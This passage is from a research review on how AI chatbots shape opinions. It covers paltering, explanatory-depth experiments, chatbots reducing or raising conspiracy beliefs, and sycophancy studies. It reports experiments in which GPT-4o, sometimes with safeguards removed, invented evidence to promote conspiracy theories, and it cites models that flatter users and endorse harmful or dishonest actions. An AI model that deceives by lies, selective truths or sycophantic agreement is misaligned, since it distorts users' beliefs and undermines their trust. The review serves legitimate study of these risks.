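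Perfect accuracy wouldn't fully solve the problem, because true claims can mislead. *JANUS* (2026), a test of how language models distort information, draws on earlier research into selective emphasis and "paltering", the use of true statements to create a false impression. A chatbot could truthfully tell the woman that households like hers would pay less under a land tax, and leave out that her retired neighbour with a large garden would pay much more. A fact-checker who rates each claim separately would rate them all accurate. Such omissions are also hard to judge consistently. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), both human and AI judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category.

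Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that a persuasive chatbot should be compared with whatever it replaces, since much political advocacy is already selective or misleading. A one-sided chatbot might leave the woman better informed if she would otherwise have read only a leaflet from the landowners' association, but it would probably leave her worse informed than a balanced article would.

Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade faster, so how long the changes last could indicate whether people had weighed the arguments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that chatbots' effects did not fade faster than human persuaders' effects. But little of either remained after five to ten months. In the *Science* study, a conversation also lost a larger share of its effect within a month than a short message did. A more direct test would be to show people the omitted facts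 and corrections to the false claims, then count how many keep their new opinion.

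## Do people change their opinions when they discover how little they can explain?

The woman whose support for the land tax rose from 40 to 55 may have changed her mind partly because she feels she understands it. If so, her support should weaken when she tries to explain the tax to a neighbour and gets stuck. Psychologists began testing this idea on real policies almost ten years before ChatGPT appeared.

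### Explaining a policy or giving reasons for a view

Fernbach and colleagues recruited 198 Americans online and asked them about six policies, including a national flat tax, single-payer health care and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. People rated their understanding of all six from 1 to 7, explained step by step how two of them would work, and rated those two again. Some also rated their support for the policies, from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour), before and after explaining. The rest did so only afterward.

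Average understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45. To see whether opinions became more moderate, the researchers measured how far each rating was from the middle of the scale, with a 1 or a 7 counting as 3 and a 4 counting as 0. Among the 87 people who rated their support twice, the average distance fell from 1.41 to 1.28, as if one rating in eight had moved one point towards the middle. There was hardly any change for two of the policies, merit pay for teachers and a higher retirement age.

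People may feel obliged to tone down an earlier answer after writing a poor explanation, but this probably doesn't account for the whole result. Those who rated their support only after explaining had no earlier answer to tone down, and their average distance from the middle of the scale was 1.19, also below the first group's starting point of 1.41.

In the second experiment, 47 people explained policies and 65 listed their reasons for supporting or opposing them. Explaining lowered people's ratings of their understanding more than listing reasons did. It also made their positions more moderate, while listing reasons left them about as extreme as before. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that people can give reasons without knowing much. For example, someone can support a land tax because "nobody made the land, so nobody should profit from owning it" without knowing what the tax would do to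 rents. However, the groups were small, and the difference in how far their positions moved was borderline statistically significant.

The third experiment tested behaviour. After explaining a policy or listing reasons, 92 people received a 20-cent bonus that they could keep, turn down or donate to a group campaigning for or against the policy. Among people with the strongest views, those who had explained the policy were less likely to donate than those who had listed reasons. The researchers conclude that explaining reduced donations, but the experiment had no group that skipped both tasks, so listing reasons may instead have increased them.

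Fernbach and colleagues think that explaining makes people uncertain, and that uncertainty makes them more moderate. In the first experiment, people whose ratings of their understanding fell further were less certain of their positions (a correlation of 0.31) and held less extreme ones at the end (0.19). These correlations use people's final positions, not how far they had moved, so they could also arise if people who never cared much about cap-and-trade find it easier to admit that they can't explain it. The second experiment compared the fall in ratings with the change in positions and found a correlation of 0.34, but among only 47 people.

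### Larger experiments mostly failed to find the effect on opinions

In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. They registered their plans in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing the most flattering analysis afterward. People again rated their understanding lower after explaining, but their positions stayed as extreme as before. For all but one of the main effects, the new estimates were so small that the original experiments would have had little chance of detecting them. They did confirm the older finding that people who justify a belief come to hold it more strongly.

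Yılmaz's (2021) master's thesis, *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in Moral Versus Non-Moral Issues*, reports two further replications, with 241 and 250 people. Explaining did not moderate people's positions more than listing reasons did, on either moral or non-moral issues. The largest study, *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (Walker, Zhang and Cheng, 2024), tested 5,139 people in Hong Kong after the city's political conflict and found that positions were more extreme when people had to set out their understanding of a policy. The policies in this study were more controversial than those in the American studies, and people asked to explain a controversial policy may end up arguing for or against it.

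Some philosophers and psychologists still regard the moderating effect as real. Levy (2023), in *Too humble for words*, lists three later papers as successful replications. One of them, Voelkel, Brandt and Colombo's *I Know That I Know Nothing*, is weaker support than this suggests. It tested whether exposing the illusion would make people less prejudiced against those with different views, and its first experiment, with 296 people, did not support the prediction.

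The larger, preregistered experiments deserve more weight than the small original ones. They support the claim that explaining a policy makes people feel they understand it less, but they give little reason to expect that it also changes their opinions.

### Do only some opinions depend on understanding?

Steven Sloman, who worked on the 2013 experiments, and Marc-Lluís Vives attribute the failures to differences in why people support policies. People support some policies for the results they expect. They support others because of "protected values", which they refuse to trade for anything else, or because support marks them as loyal party members. In their view, finding out that you can't explain how a policy works should matter only when you support it for its results.

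Sloman and Vives tested this in 2022 by asking people to explain four policies. They expected people to judge the cancellation of student debt and a cap on prescription prices by their consequences, and to judge background checks for gun buyers and stricter conditions for US citizenship by protected values. According to Levy, people rated their understanding of all four policies lower after explaining them, but their positions became more moderate only on student debt and prescription prices.

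Sloman and Vives suggest that Crawford and Ruscio may have found no effect with the original policies because of the eight years between the two papers, since a policy that people once judged by its results can become a test of party loyalty. That is possible, but health care and carbon emissions were already bitterly partisan issues in the United States in 2013. The test also used only two policies of each kind, which could differ in many other ways. Yılmaz used a pilot study to sort issues into moral and non-moral ones, then found no sign that explaining had more effect on the non-moral ones. Sloman and Vives's account would lead one to expect a different result, but this doesn't refute it, because moral issues and protected values are not quite the same thing.

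Their account would be easier to test on a policy that no party has adopted. Few people are loyal to a position on land taxes, for example, so if explaining a policy ever moderates people's opinions, explaining land taxes should.

#### Should people be less sure of what they can't explain?

Sloman and his colleagues present moderation as an improvement, but Levy disagrees. Hardly anyone can judge a vaccination policy from their own knowledge, but many people are right to support one because they have good reason to trust the experts. When such a person finds that they can't explain how vaccines work, they have learned only about their own knowledge, not about vaccines. Levy thinks they should rethink why they hold the belief but hold it just as firmly.

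This argument is strongest where experts are reliable, and Levy accepts that on some policies experts may do little better than anyone else. A person who was relying on her own understanding of the land tax also has good reason to be less sure of her opinion when that understanding turns out to be poor. But if most people take their opinions from experts or parties they trust, that would explain why Crawford and Ruscio's participants could lose their sense of understanding and keep their opinions.

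### Does feeling ignorant make people easier to persuade?

Trying to explain a policy might make people more open to the next good argument, even if it doesn't change their opinion by itself. Humiston tested this in her graduate thesis at MIT, supervised by David Rand. She first confirmed, with a much larger sample than earlier researchers had used, that people rate their understanding of a policy lower after trying to explain it. She then ran an experiment with a crossed design, in which two factors are varied independently.

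For the land tax, the design has four groups. Half of the participants first try to explain the tax, and half do not. Within each half, some people then read an argument for the tax and others don't. If the argument raises support by 6 points among people who explained nothing and by 9 points among people who tried to explain the tax, the attempt made them more open to argument. Each figure compares people who read the argument with people in the same half who didn't, so it excludes any effect that explaining has on its own.

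Humiston expected the argument to have more effect on people who had tried to explain the policy, but it had less. She concludes that researchers may be wrong about how persuasion and understanding are related. There are several possible explanations. People who have just failed to explain a policy may not trust themselves to judge an argument about it, so they keep their opinion. They may have spent the explanation task rehearsing what they already thought, which tends to strengthen beliefs. Or the task may have tired or annoyed them, so they read the argument less carefully. The result is a good reason to doubt that feeling ignorant makes people easier to persuade, but one experiment is not enough to establish that the feeling makes them harder to persuade.

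Failing to explain an issue seems to make people more receptive to expert opinion. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion* (Meyers, Turpin and colleagues, 2020) reports five studies with 2,650 participants in all. Participants gave their opinions on economic questions, such as how trade with China affects the US economy. They then learned what most economists or most members of the public thought, and could revise their answers. Ordinarily, they revised their answers no more in response to economists than to the public. After trying and failing to explain the issue, they revised them more in response to economists than to the public.

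Both results can be right, because Humiston's participants read an argument, while these participants learned only who held an opinion. People who feel they don't understand a subject may stop weighing arguments and rely more on the source. The effect is a difference between experts and the public, so it could arise partly because people paid less attention to the public. If people do rely more on the source, a person who feels ignorant about land taxes will be easier for a chatbot to persuade only if she regards the chatbot as an expert. A chatbot is an unusual expert because it answers questions on every subject. PsyPost's *Exposing gaps in knowledge makes people more receptive to expert opinion* reports that the researchers have begun to study a similar case, in which a doctor gives an opinion on economics or an economist on a diagnosis.

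#### From one topic to another

People in the 2020 studies also deferred more to economists after failing to explain something unrelated to economics, such as how a helicopter takes off or how a city recycles its waste. That result led the same laboratory to its later experiments on zippers and snow. Meyers and colleagues describe an unpublished manuscript by Roeder and Nelson that found a similar effect for policies. People who had tried to explain a flat tax rated their understanding of merit pay for teachers lower as well. Roeder and Nelson had no comparison group that skipped the explanation, so some of that drop may come from rating the same thing twice.

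The helicopter result, like the snow result, suggests that people lose confidence in their understanding generally. If so, researchers can lower people's confidence in their understanding of the land tax without making them think about the tax, which rules out the possibility that they are rehearsing their own views.

The loss of confidence may not last, however. In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, people who returned after a week still somewhat overestimated their understanding, both of devices they had explained the first time and of new ones. Explaining lowered their ratings again, by more than it had the week before.

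### Two experiments involving chatbots

In *ChatGPT and the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* (Elsayed and Verheyen, 2024), 170 students, most of them at university, rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how ChatGPT works, how likely they were to submit ready-made text from it in an assignment, and how morally acceptable that would be. Then 80 tried to explain how ChatGPT produces and checks its answers, while the other 90 read a university's warning against using it. Everyone answered the same three questions again.

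At the start, students who thought they understood ChatGPT better were more likely to say they would submit its text (a correlation of 0.40). Students who tried to explain ChatGPT lowered their ratings of their understanding, but their intentions to submit its text stayed the same. The students whose ratings changed most did not change their intentions more than the others.

Reading the warning made students think they understood ChatGPT better, although it contained nothing about how ChatGPT works. Perceived understanding went down in the other group, but on average students' intentions didn't change in either group.

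There are reasons to be cautious about Elsayed and Verheyen's result. Students initially rated their likelihood of submitting ChatGPT's text at only 2.9 out of 7 on average, so the rating had little room to fall, and some students may have understated it. About 36% of the explanations described what ChatGPT is for and how to use it, not how it works, so many students may never have noticed the gaps in their knowledge. It is also hard to see why not knowing how ChatGPT works should stop anyone from handing in its essays, since people drive without being able to explain an engine. The result is therefore weaker evidence about political policies, because how a policy works bears directly on whether it is a good idea.

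For the other experiment, described in *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot to imitate street epistemology, a style of conversation in which one person asks another how they came to believe something and how reliable that method is. The chatbot asked people for their reasons for believing a conspiracy theory, and then about their doubts, without offering facts or counterarguments.

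The survey included 2,036 Americans. Those in the main part rated seven conspiracy theories from 0 to 10, and for each person the researchers picked a theory that person had rated at least 6. People then discussed that theory with the chatbot, wrote down their reservations about it, or wrote down their reasons for believing it. Belief fell on average in all three groups, and the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance.

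Even the text box may have had no effect. Meyer, Enders and colleagues had no group that only rated the theory twice. They chose each theory because the person had just rated it highly, and some high ratings are partly due to chance, so the average would probably have fallen anyway. Ratings also fell among people who listed reasons for their belief. This makes chance a more likely explanation, because Fernbach and colleagues found that people's views did not moderate after they listed reasons, and Crawford and Ruscio found that justifying a belief strengthens it.

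Belief did not detectably fall among people most inclined to see conspiracies everywhere, the ones such a chatbot would most need to reach. Another group wrote about their doubts over ordinary claims about food, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, and their belief fell about as much. If questioning does weaken beliefs, it may weaken sound ones as easily as unsound ones, which is another form of Levy's worry. The experiment also didn't measure how well people felt they understood the theories, so it can't show whether a loss of perceived understanding played any part.

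### Three ways persuasion and understanding could be connected

A chatbot might persuade the woman to support the land tax by making her feel she understands it. It might instead show her that she doesn't understand it, making her less sure of her old opinion. Or it might persuade her with facts that favour the tax, without her sense of understanding playing any part. These hypotheses make different predictions.

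| Why the chatbot persuades | Her perceived understanding after the chat | A chatbot that gives no facts | If she then tries to explain the tax and fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gives her a feeling of understanding | Rises, and rises most in people who change their minds most | Persuades if its explanation feels clear | Her new support weakens |
| It shows her that she doesn't understand | Falls before her opinion changes | Persuades by asking questions | Little changes, because she already knew |
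| It gives her facts | May rise or fall, with no effect on her opinion | Persuades little | Her new support stays |

The second hypothesis has the least support. Humiston's participants became harder to persuade after trying to explain a policy, and the street epistemologist did no better than a writing task. Chatbots that argue a case have produced much larger effects than any of these experiments, usually without asking people to explain anything.

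The third hypothesis fits the finding that chatbots are much less persuasive when researchers forbid them to use facts. But that finding doesn't rule out the first hypothesis, because facts may be what makes people feel they understand. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues' petition experiment, the versions of the chatbot that left people feeling they had learned most also changed attitudes most. The feeling of understanding may have changed people's attitudes, or the facts may have changed them directly while also teaching people something. *Learning Through Dialogue* also leaves this question open, because it linked explanation to confidence but didn't show that confidence changes anyone's position.

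In experiments, people mostly do not become more moderate when they lose their sense of understanding. The first hypothesis would be stronger if they did. But the opinions in those experiments were often years old, and an opinion that someone formed ten minutes ago from one explanation may depend much more on feeling that she has understood it.

None of these experiments settles the matter, because none of them had a chatbot argue for a policy while the researchers changed people's sense of understanding separately from the facts they received. One that did could use a policy few people have taken sides on, such as the land tax. Everyone would begin by rating their support for it and their understanding of it. The researchers would then randomly assign people to three groups:

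- One group tries to explain how a helicopter takes off, which should lower their confidence in their understanding of other things.
- Another reads a short neutral description of the tax with photos that add no information, which should raise it.
- The third reads the same description without photos.

The first group would also read the description, so everyone would have the same information. Half of each group would then talk to a chatbot that uses facts to argue for the tax, and half to one that discusses something unrelated. Afterward, everyone would rate their support and understanding again, write an explanation of the tax for an expert to grade, and then rate their support once more.

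If feeling that they understand persuades people, the chatbot should work best on the group that saw the photos, and support should fall back among people who struggled to write the explanation. If feeling ignorant opens people to persuasion, it should work best on the helicopter group. If only the facts matter, it should work equally well on all three groups. The photos might also make the chatbot's arguments more believable without affecting how well people feel they understand, so the researchers would want to test a second way of raising that feeling before trusting the result.

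Such an experiment would have to be large. If the standard deviation of support is 30 points, detecting a 3-point difference between two groups in how much the chatbot changes their support would take roughly 3,100 people in each of the six combinations, or nearly 19,000 in all. The *Science* study of AI persuasion had more than twice that many participants, and adjusting for people's starting opinions would considerably reduce the number needed.

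## Can AI correct false beliefs, and can it create them?

Researchers who study conspiracy theories can ask whether a conversation left people closer to the truth or further from it, because whether NASA faked the moon landings, for example, is a question of fact. It is hard to say whether someone whose support for a land tax changes is better off, since that support rests partly on their values.

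### Talking people out of a conspiracy theory

Psychologists have often explained belief in conspiracy theories by the needs it meets, such as a desire for certainty or control. If people believe a theory because it meets a need, evidence against it should make little difference. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that earlier attempts to change believers' minds had used evidence that was too general. People can believe the same theory for different reasons, and a standard rebuttal may not address those reasons.

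They tested this on more than 2,000 Americans in two experiments with GPT-4 Turbo:

1. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had led them to it.
2. The AI summarised the theory in a sentence, and participants rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who gave it at least 50.
3. About 60% of these people then had a three-round conversation with a chatbot that had their reasons in front of it and argued against the theory. The others chatted about something unrelated, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats.
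4. Everyone rated the theory again.

The conversations took about eight minutes. Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. In both experiments, people who heard the case against their theory lost about a fifth of their original belief. In the first experiment, 27% of them ended up below the middle of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Most of the others still thought their theory was more likely true than false.

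People in the first experiment rated their theory again after ten days and after two months, and their belief had not detectably recovered. Even if everyone who missed the follow-up had gone back to their original rating, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. The political conversations in the *Science* study lost more than half their effect within a month. One possible reason for the difference is that people keep hearing both sides of a political issue, whereas few come across new arguments about the moon landings.

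In the first experiment, belief in conspiracy theories that the conversation hadn't covered also fell slightly. Of 128 claims from a sample of the conversations, a professional fact-checker rated 127 as true and one as misleading.

#### The correction of 2026

The paper's data contained errors. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the researchers had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and that a coding mistake had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data, with 2,094 participants instead of 2,190. Belief still fell by about 20%, and the effect still lasted two months. The more detailed figures here come from the original paper, so some may have changed slightly.

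Independent replications are more reassuring than a reanalysis by the original team. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth, and his students reproduced the results in two experiments.

### Do the facts matter, or the messenger?

In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues tested eight versions of these conversations on 1,297 people. The conversations failed to reduce belief only when the chatbot had to argue without facts. Belief fell even when the chatbot openly said it wanted to change the person's mind, or offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. Each version had only about 160 people, so a chatbot without facts could still have an effect too small to detect. The result fits the experiment by Meyer and colleagues, in which a chatbot that asked questions instead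 of giving facts did no better than a writing task.

People might also have listened because they saw a machine as neutral. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an expert, but all of them were talking to GPT-4o. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and the label made no detectable difference. Belief in other poorly supported claims, such as pseudoscience, fell by about 5 points. The study had no control conversation, but belief barely changed in the control groups of the 2024 experiments, so most of the 10-point fall is probably due to the conversations.

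Of the people told they were talking to an expert, 45% later wrote descriptions that showed they thought the expert was human, and 21% suspected it was an AI. The rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

The label did matter in a later experiment on COVID-19. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 554 people in the US and UK with negative views of the COVID-19 vaccine. Compared with a control conversation, conspiracy beliefs fell by 7.9 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by 13.8 points among those who thought they were talking to a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. People also rated the supposed human as more neutral. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison,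 2026) found that warning people of a chatbot's political bias also makes it less persuasive.

Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. Those who remained may have been more trusting than average, which would exaggerate the advantage of the human label. Still, knowing that the chatbot was an AI did not make it more effective in either experiment, which suggests that its effect came mainly from what it said.

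### The average across trials

In November 2026 Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg released the first version of the AI Trials Observatory, a review of randomised trials on how AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs, which they plan to update as new trials appear. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites the review's estimate that AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. If beliefs follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the control group to about the 33rd percentile of belief.

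The two 2024 experiments found larger effects, of 1.15 and 0.79 SD, partly because they included only people who rated their theory at 50 or above. These people's ratings varied less than the whole population's would, with an SD of about 15 points. With an SD of 30 points, the same 16.8-point effect would have been 0.56 SD.

A chatbot may also have fewer facts to draw on when a theory is new. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* tested 789 Americans in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, when investigators had established few facts. The chatbot relied partly on urging caution and critical thinking, and belief fell by 0.38 SD. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues report in *Dialogues on Democracy* that conversations tailored to people's own beliefs also reduced false beliefs about stolen elections.

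### The same conversation in reverse

*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* reports three experiments by Costello, Pennycook, Rand and others in which 2,724 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers kept only people whose belief was between 25 and 75 out of 100, then randomly assigned each a chatbot that argued for or against the theory.

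The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In both, the instructions allowed the chatbot to lie and invent evidence. In the third, the standard version had to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Fall in belief when it argued against the theory (points) | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Average accuracy of claims against and for the theory (out of 100) |
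|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.7 | 79 and 70 |
| Standard | 12.9 | 11.9 | 89 and 77 |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 11.2 | 4.8 | 91 and 90 |

In the first two experiments, the chatbot raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it. OpenAI's standard safeguards made no detectable difference, because the model with them argued for a conspiracy theory as readily as the model without them. That result applies to GPT-4o, and newer models may refuse more often.

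These experiments had no comparison group that had a neutral conversation, so the figures are changes from people's starting points. Random assignment shows that the two chatbots in the first experiment left people about 26 points apart, but not how much of that gap each one caused. If belief would have fallen by 2 points anyway, the chatbot that raised belief did so by 2 points more than the table shows, and the one that lowered it did so by 2 points less.

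People also preferred the chatbot that argued for the theory. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger (4.1 out of 5, versus 3.8), said it gave them more new information, and increased their trust in AI more after talking to it. They had picked theories they found partly believable, so they may have enjoyed hearing support for them. Their ratings of the arguments were a poor guide to the arguments' accuracy.

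#### Correcting the chatbot's claims afterward

After hearing the case for a theory, participants learned that the AI might have misled them. They then talked to a second chatbot, which had read the first conversation and rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it fell by 14.6 points, to 3.2 points below where it had started.

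The new beliefs were therefore easy to reverse within minutes, but the conditions were favourable because the researchers admitted the deception and checked that participants had understood. Outside a study, someone misled by a chatbot may never find out. No group received the admission without the second conversation, so the experiments can't show how much the rebuttals in that conversation added.

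#### Telling the chatbot to be accurate

Telling the chatbot to be accurate cut the rise in belief from 11.9 points to 4.8 and left it about as good at arguing against theories as before. The rise shrank partly because the chatbot failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In those conversations, it often began by supporting the theory, then turned against it as it set out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in the conversations where it failed to argue for the theory.

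In the remaining 85%, belief must have risen by about 8 points on average to produce the overall figure of 4.8:

(0.85 × 8.2) − (0.15 × 14.4) ≈ 4.8

The paper describes the effect in these conversations as 67% smaller than in the second experiment. But 8 points is about 67% *of* the earlier 11.9, so the reduction was probably closer to a third. If so, the instruction is a weaker safeguard than the paper's figure suggests when the chatbot complies with the request.

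A chatbot can raise belief by 8 points with mostly accurate claims because it can choose which ones to mention. It might palter by listing every real oddity in the investigation of President Kennedy's assassination and leaving out the ordinary explanations. Whoever sets up the chatbot also decides whether to include the instruction. A company can add it to its own product, but someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory will leave it out.

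### Does truth have an advantage?

The experiments don't establish that chatbots can create false beliefs as easily as they correct them. The 2024 experiments tested people who already believed a theory, some of them firmly, while the 2026 experiments tested people who were undecided, with an average belief of about 55. The 2026 experiments excluded anyone below 25, so they don't show whether a chatbot could change the mind of someone who is confident that the moon landings were real. Corrections lasted at least two months, but the experiments couldn't measure how long the new false beliefs would last, because the researchers had to reverse them almost immediately for ethical reasons.

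Among undecided people, truth had no advantage on average when the chatbot was free to lie. The researchers see a hint of an advantage in the larger changes. In the first experiment, belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of people who heard the case against their theory, but in only 8% of those who heard the case for it. The scale may explain some of this difference, because the average starting point was above the middle, and someone who starts at 65, for example, can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40.

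Truth did have an advantage when both chatbots had to be accurate. Among theories that the chatbot was willing to argue both for and against, the case against a theory moved people about 3 points further than the case for it, with a plausible range from just above zero to 6 points. So the advantage came mainly from the instruction to be accurate, and people's ability to spot weak arguments contributed little. Most people who look something up don't face a chatbot told to mislead them, and in Luettgau and colleagues' experiments, researching a topic with a chatbot reduced belief in false statements.

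### Why someone who is sure can still change their mind

Suppose a man is certain that the US government blew up the World Trade Center, because burning jet fuel isn't hot enough to melt steel. If someone tells him that experts reject the theory, he still has his argument, and he may decide that the experts are part of the plot. A chatbot can take away that argument by explaining that he is right about the melting point, but that steel loses much of its strength well before it melts, so the buildings could collapse without explosives.

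A conspiracy believer's certainty reflects the arguments he has met so far. Costello and colleagues point out that committed believers often know more about their theory than the people who argue with them. A believer may therefore never have heard a good answer to his theory. The researchers cite an average effect of only 0.16 standard deviations for earlier attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs, most of which gave everyone the same material.

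This is also part of the reason people who fail to explain a policy usually keep their opinion of it. They learn that they understand the policy less well than they thought, but they don't learn any new facts about it, as the man did about steel.

Facts can therefore change minds, even among people with firm beliefs, but motives probably still matter. Among people who said their theory was extremely important to their worldview, the 2024 conversations reduced belief by only 5.8 points, with a plausible range from 0.3 to 11.4. Those people had also agreed to take a paid survey and discuss their evidence. Costello and colleagues did not test active members of conspiracy groups, and they doubt that many committed believers would choose to have such a conversation.

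## How do agreeable or politically slanted chatbots shape opinions without being told to persuade?

In most of the experiments on political opinions, researchers told the chatbot to argue for a position. Chatbots can also change what people think without being told to. Suppose the woman types that she opposes the land tax because it would force pensioners out of their homes, and the chatbot calls this an important concern and adds two more reasons to oppose the tax. Or suppose she asks a neutral question about the history of land taxes, and the chatbot answers accurately but writes mostly about the reformers who campaigned for them and barely mentions the farmers who fought them.

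The eager agreement is an example of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user regardless of the merits. The lopsided history is an example of political slant. Sycophancy should push people further in the direction they already lean, while slant should push everyone in the same direction.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political sycophancy, with 3,285 people in total. In the first, as described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, and another with a chatbot instructed to question them. A third group's chatbot had no special instructions. The control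 group talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that an agreeable chatbot made people's views 2.7 points more extreme and left them 4 points more certain. A disagreeable chatbot made people's views 2.3 points less extreme. These changes are small compared with the 13 points that chatbots achieved against human persuaders, though someone who already feels strongly about gun control has little room to become more extreme.

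The chatbot with no special instructions did not make views significantly more extreme, although the researchers had predicted it would. The experiments therefore show the effects of telling a chatbot to agree, but give little reason to think that ordinary chatbots of the time were radicalising people on these issues.

In the third experiment, some of the agreeable and disagreeable chatbots offered facts and others only expressed agreement or disagreement. The agreeable chatbots left people with more extreme views than the disagreeable ones did only when both kinds offered facts. Validation without facts made people enjoy the conversation more but didn't detectably change how extreme their views were. An agreeable chatbot thus seems to work much like a persuasive one, except that it argues for the user's own side.

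Being contradicted could make some people hold their views more strongly. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) analysed conversations between 336 people and chatbots instructed to persuade, and suggests that this happened to people with more extreme views. Rathje and colleagues found that disagreement moderated opinions on average, but a minority could still have moved the other way.

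#### Personal conflicts

People also ask chatbots to judge their personal disputes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports how 11 models responded to three kinds of message: general requests for advice, statements about harmful or dishonest actions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where other Reddit users had said the writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average. They also endorsed 47% of the harmful or dishonest actions.

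Cheng and colleagues report that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. That figure appears to be a gap in percentage points. For general advice, the human approval rate was 39% and the average difference was 48, which would mean the models approved about 87% of the time. However, the rate counts only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. For a typical model, that was 885 of 3,027 replies, so most of its advice apparently took no clear side.

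The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either approving or disapproving. Everyone rated how right they felt they were and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising.

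| Cheng and colleagues: approving compared with disapproving AI | Feeling in the right (points on a 7-point scale) | Willingness to make amends (points on a 7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.04 (62% higher) | −1.45 (28% lower) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | +1.53 (43% higher) | −1.03 (21% lower) |
| Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) | +1.04 (25% higher) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

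Neither a neutral tone nor an AI label made the approving reply less influential. The live chat produced the smallest effects of the three but was the most realistic, because people had a stake in the dispute and the approving chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so criticism may account for part of each difference by making people feel less in the right. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral comparison is hard to design because people often took neutral replies as approval. In the live chats, nobody had established who was to blame for the conflict. Some participants may have been right all along, so although the chatbot made them more convinced, it did not necessarily mislead them.

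People rated the approving replies as better and said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that gave them. They often called that chatbot "objective" or "fair". Rathje and colleagues found the same failure to recognize bias in political conversations, where people saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

### Why agreement can feel like evidence

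Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, argue that sycophancy can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly and has no wish to hear that she is right. Their argument uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. In terms of odds, the rule is:

odds after a reply = odds before it × (chance of that reply if the idea is true ÷ chance of that reply if the idea is false)

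Suppose the woman thinks it is equally likely that the land tax would or wouldn't force many pensioners to move. Her odds are 1 to 1. She mentions the idea three times, and the chatbot agrees each time. If she assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree with a true idea as with a false one, each reply doubles her odds:

1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8

Odds of 8 to 1 are a probability of 8 ÷ 9, or 89%. But if the chatbot would have agreed with her either way, each reply should multiply her odds by 1, and she should still be at 50%. Her arithmetic is correct, but her mistake was to treat the replies as evidence about pensioners when they only repeated what she typed.

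Even if the chatbot were somewhat more likely to agree with true ideas, 89% would probably be too high. The calculation treats the three replies as independent, like the opinions of three economists who have never met, but they all came from the same chatbot in the same conversation.

Batista and Griffiths concentrate on a subtler form of agreement, in which the chatbot supplies examples that fit what the user thinks. Each user starts with some evidence, settles on a hypothesis and tells the chatbot about it. An unbiased chatbot would choose its next example from the world as it is. A sycophantic one chooses from the examples that would exist if the user's hypothesis were true. For a large group of such users, they prove that:

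average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

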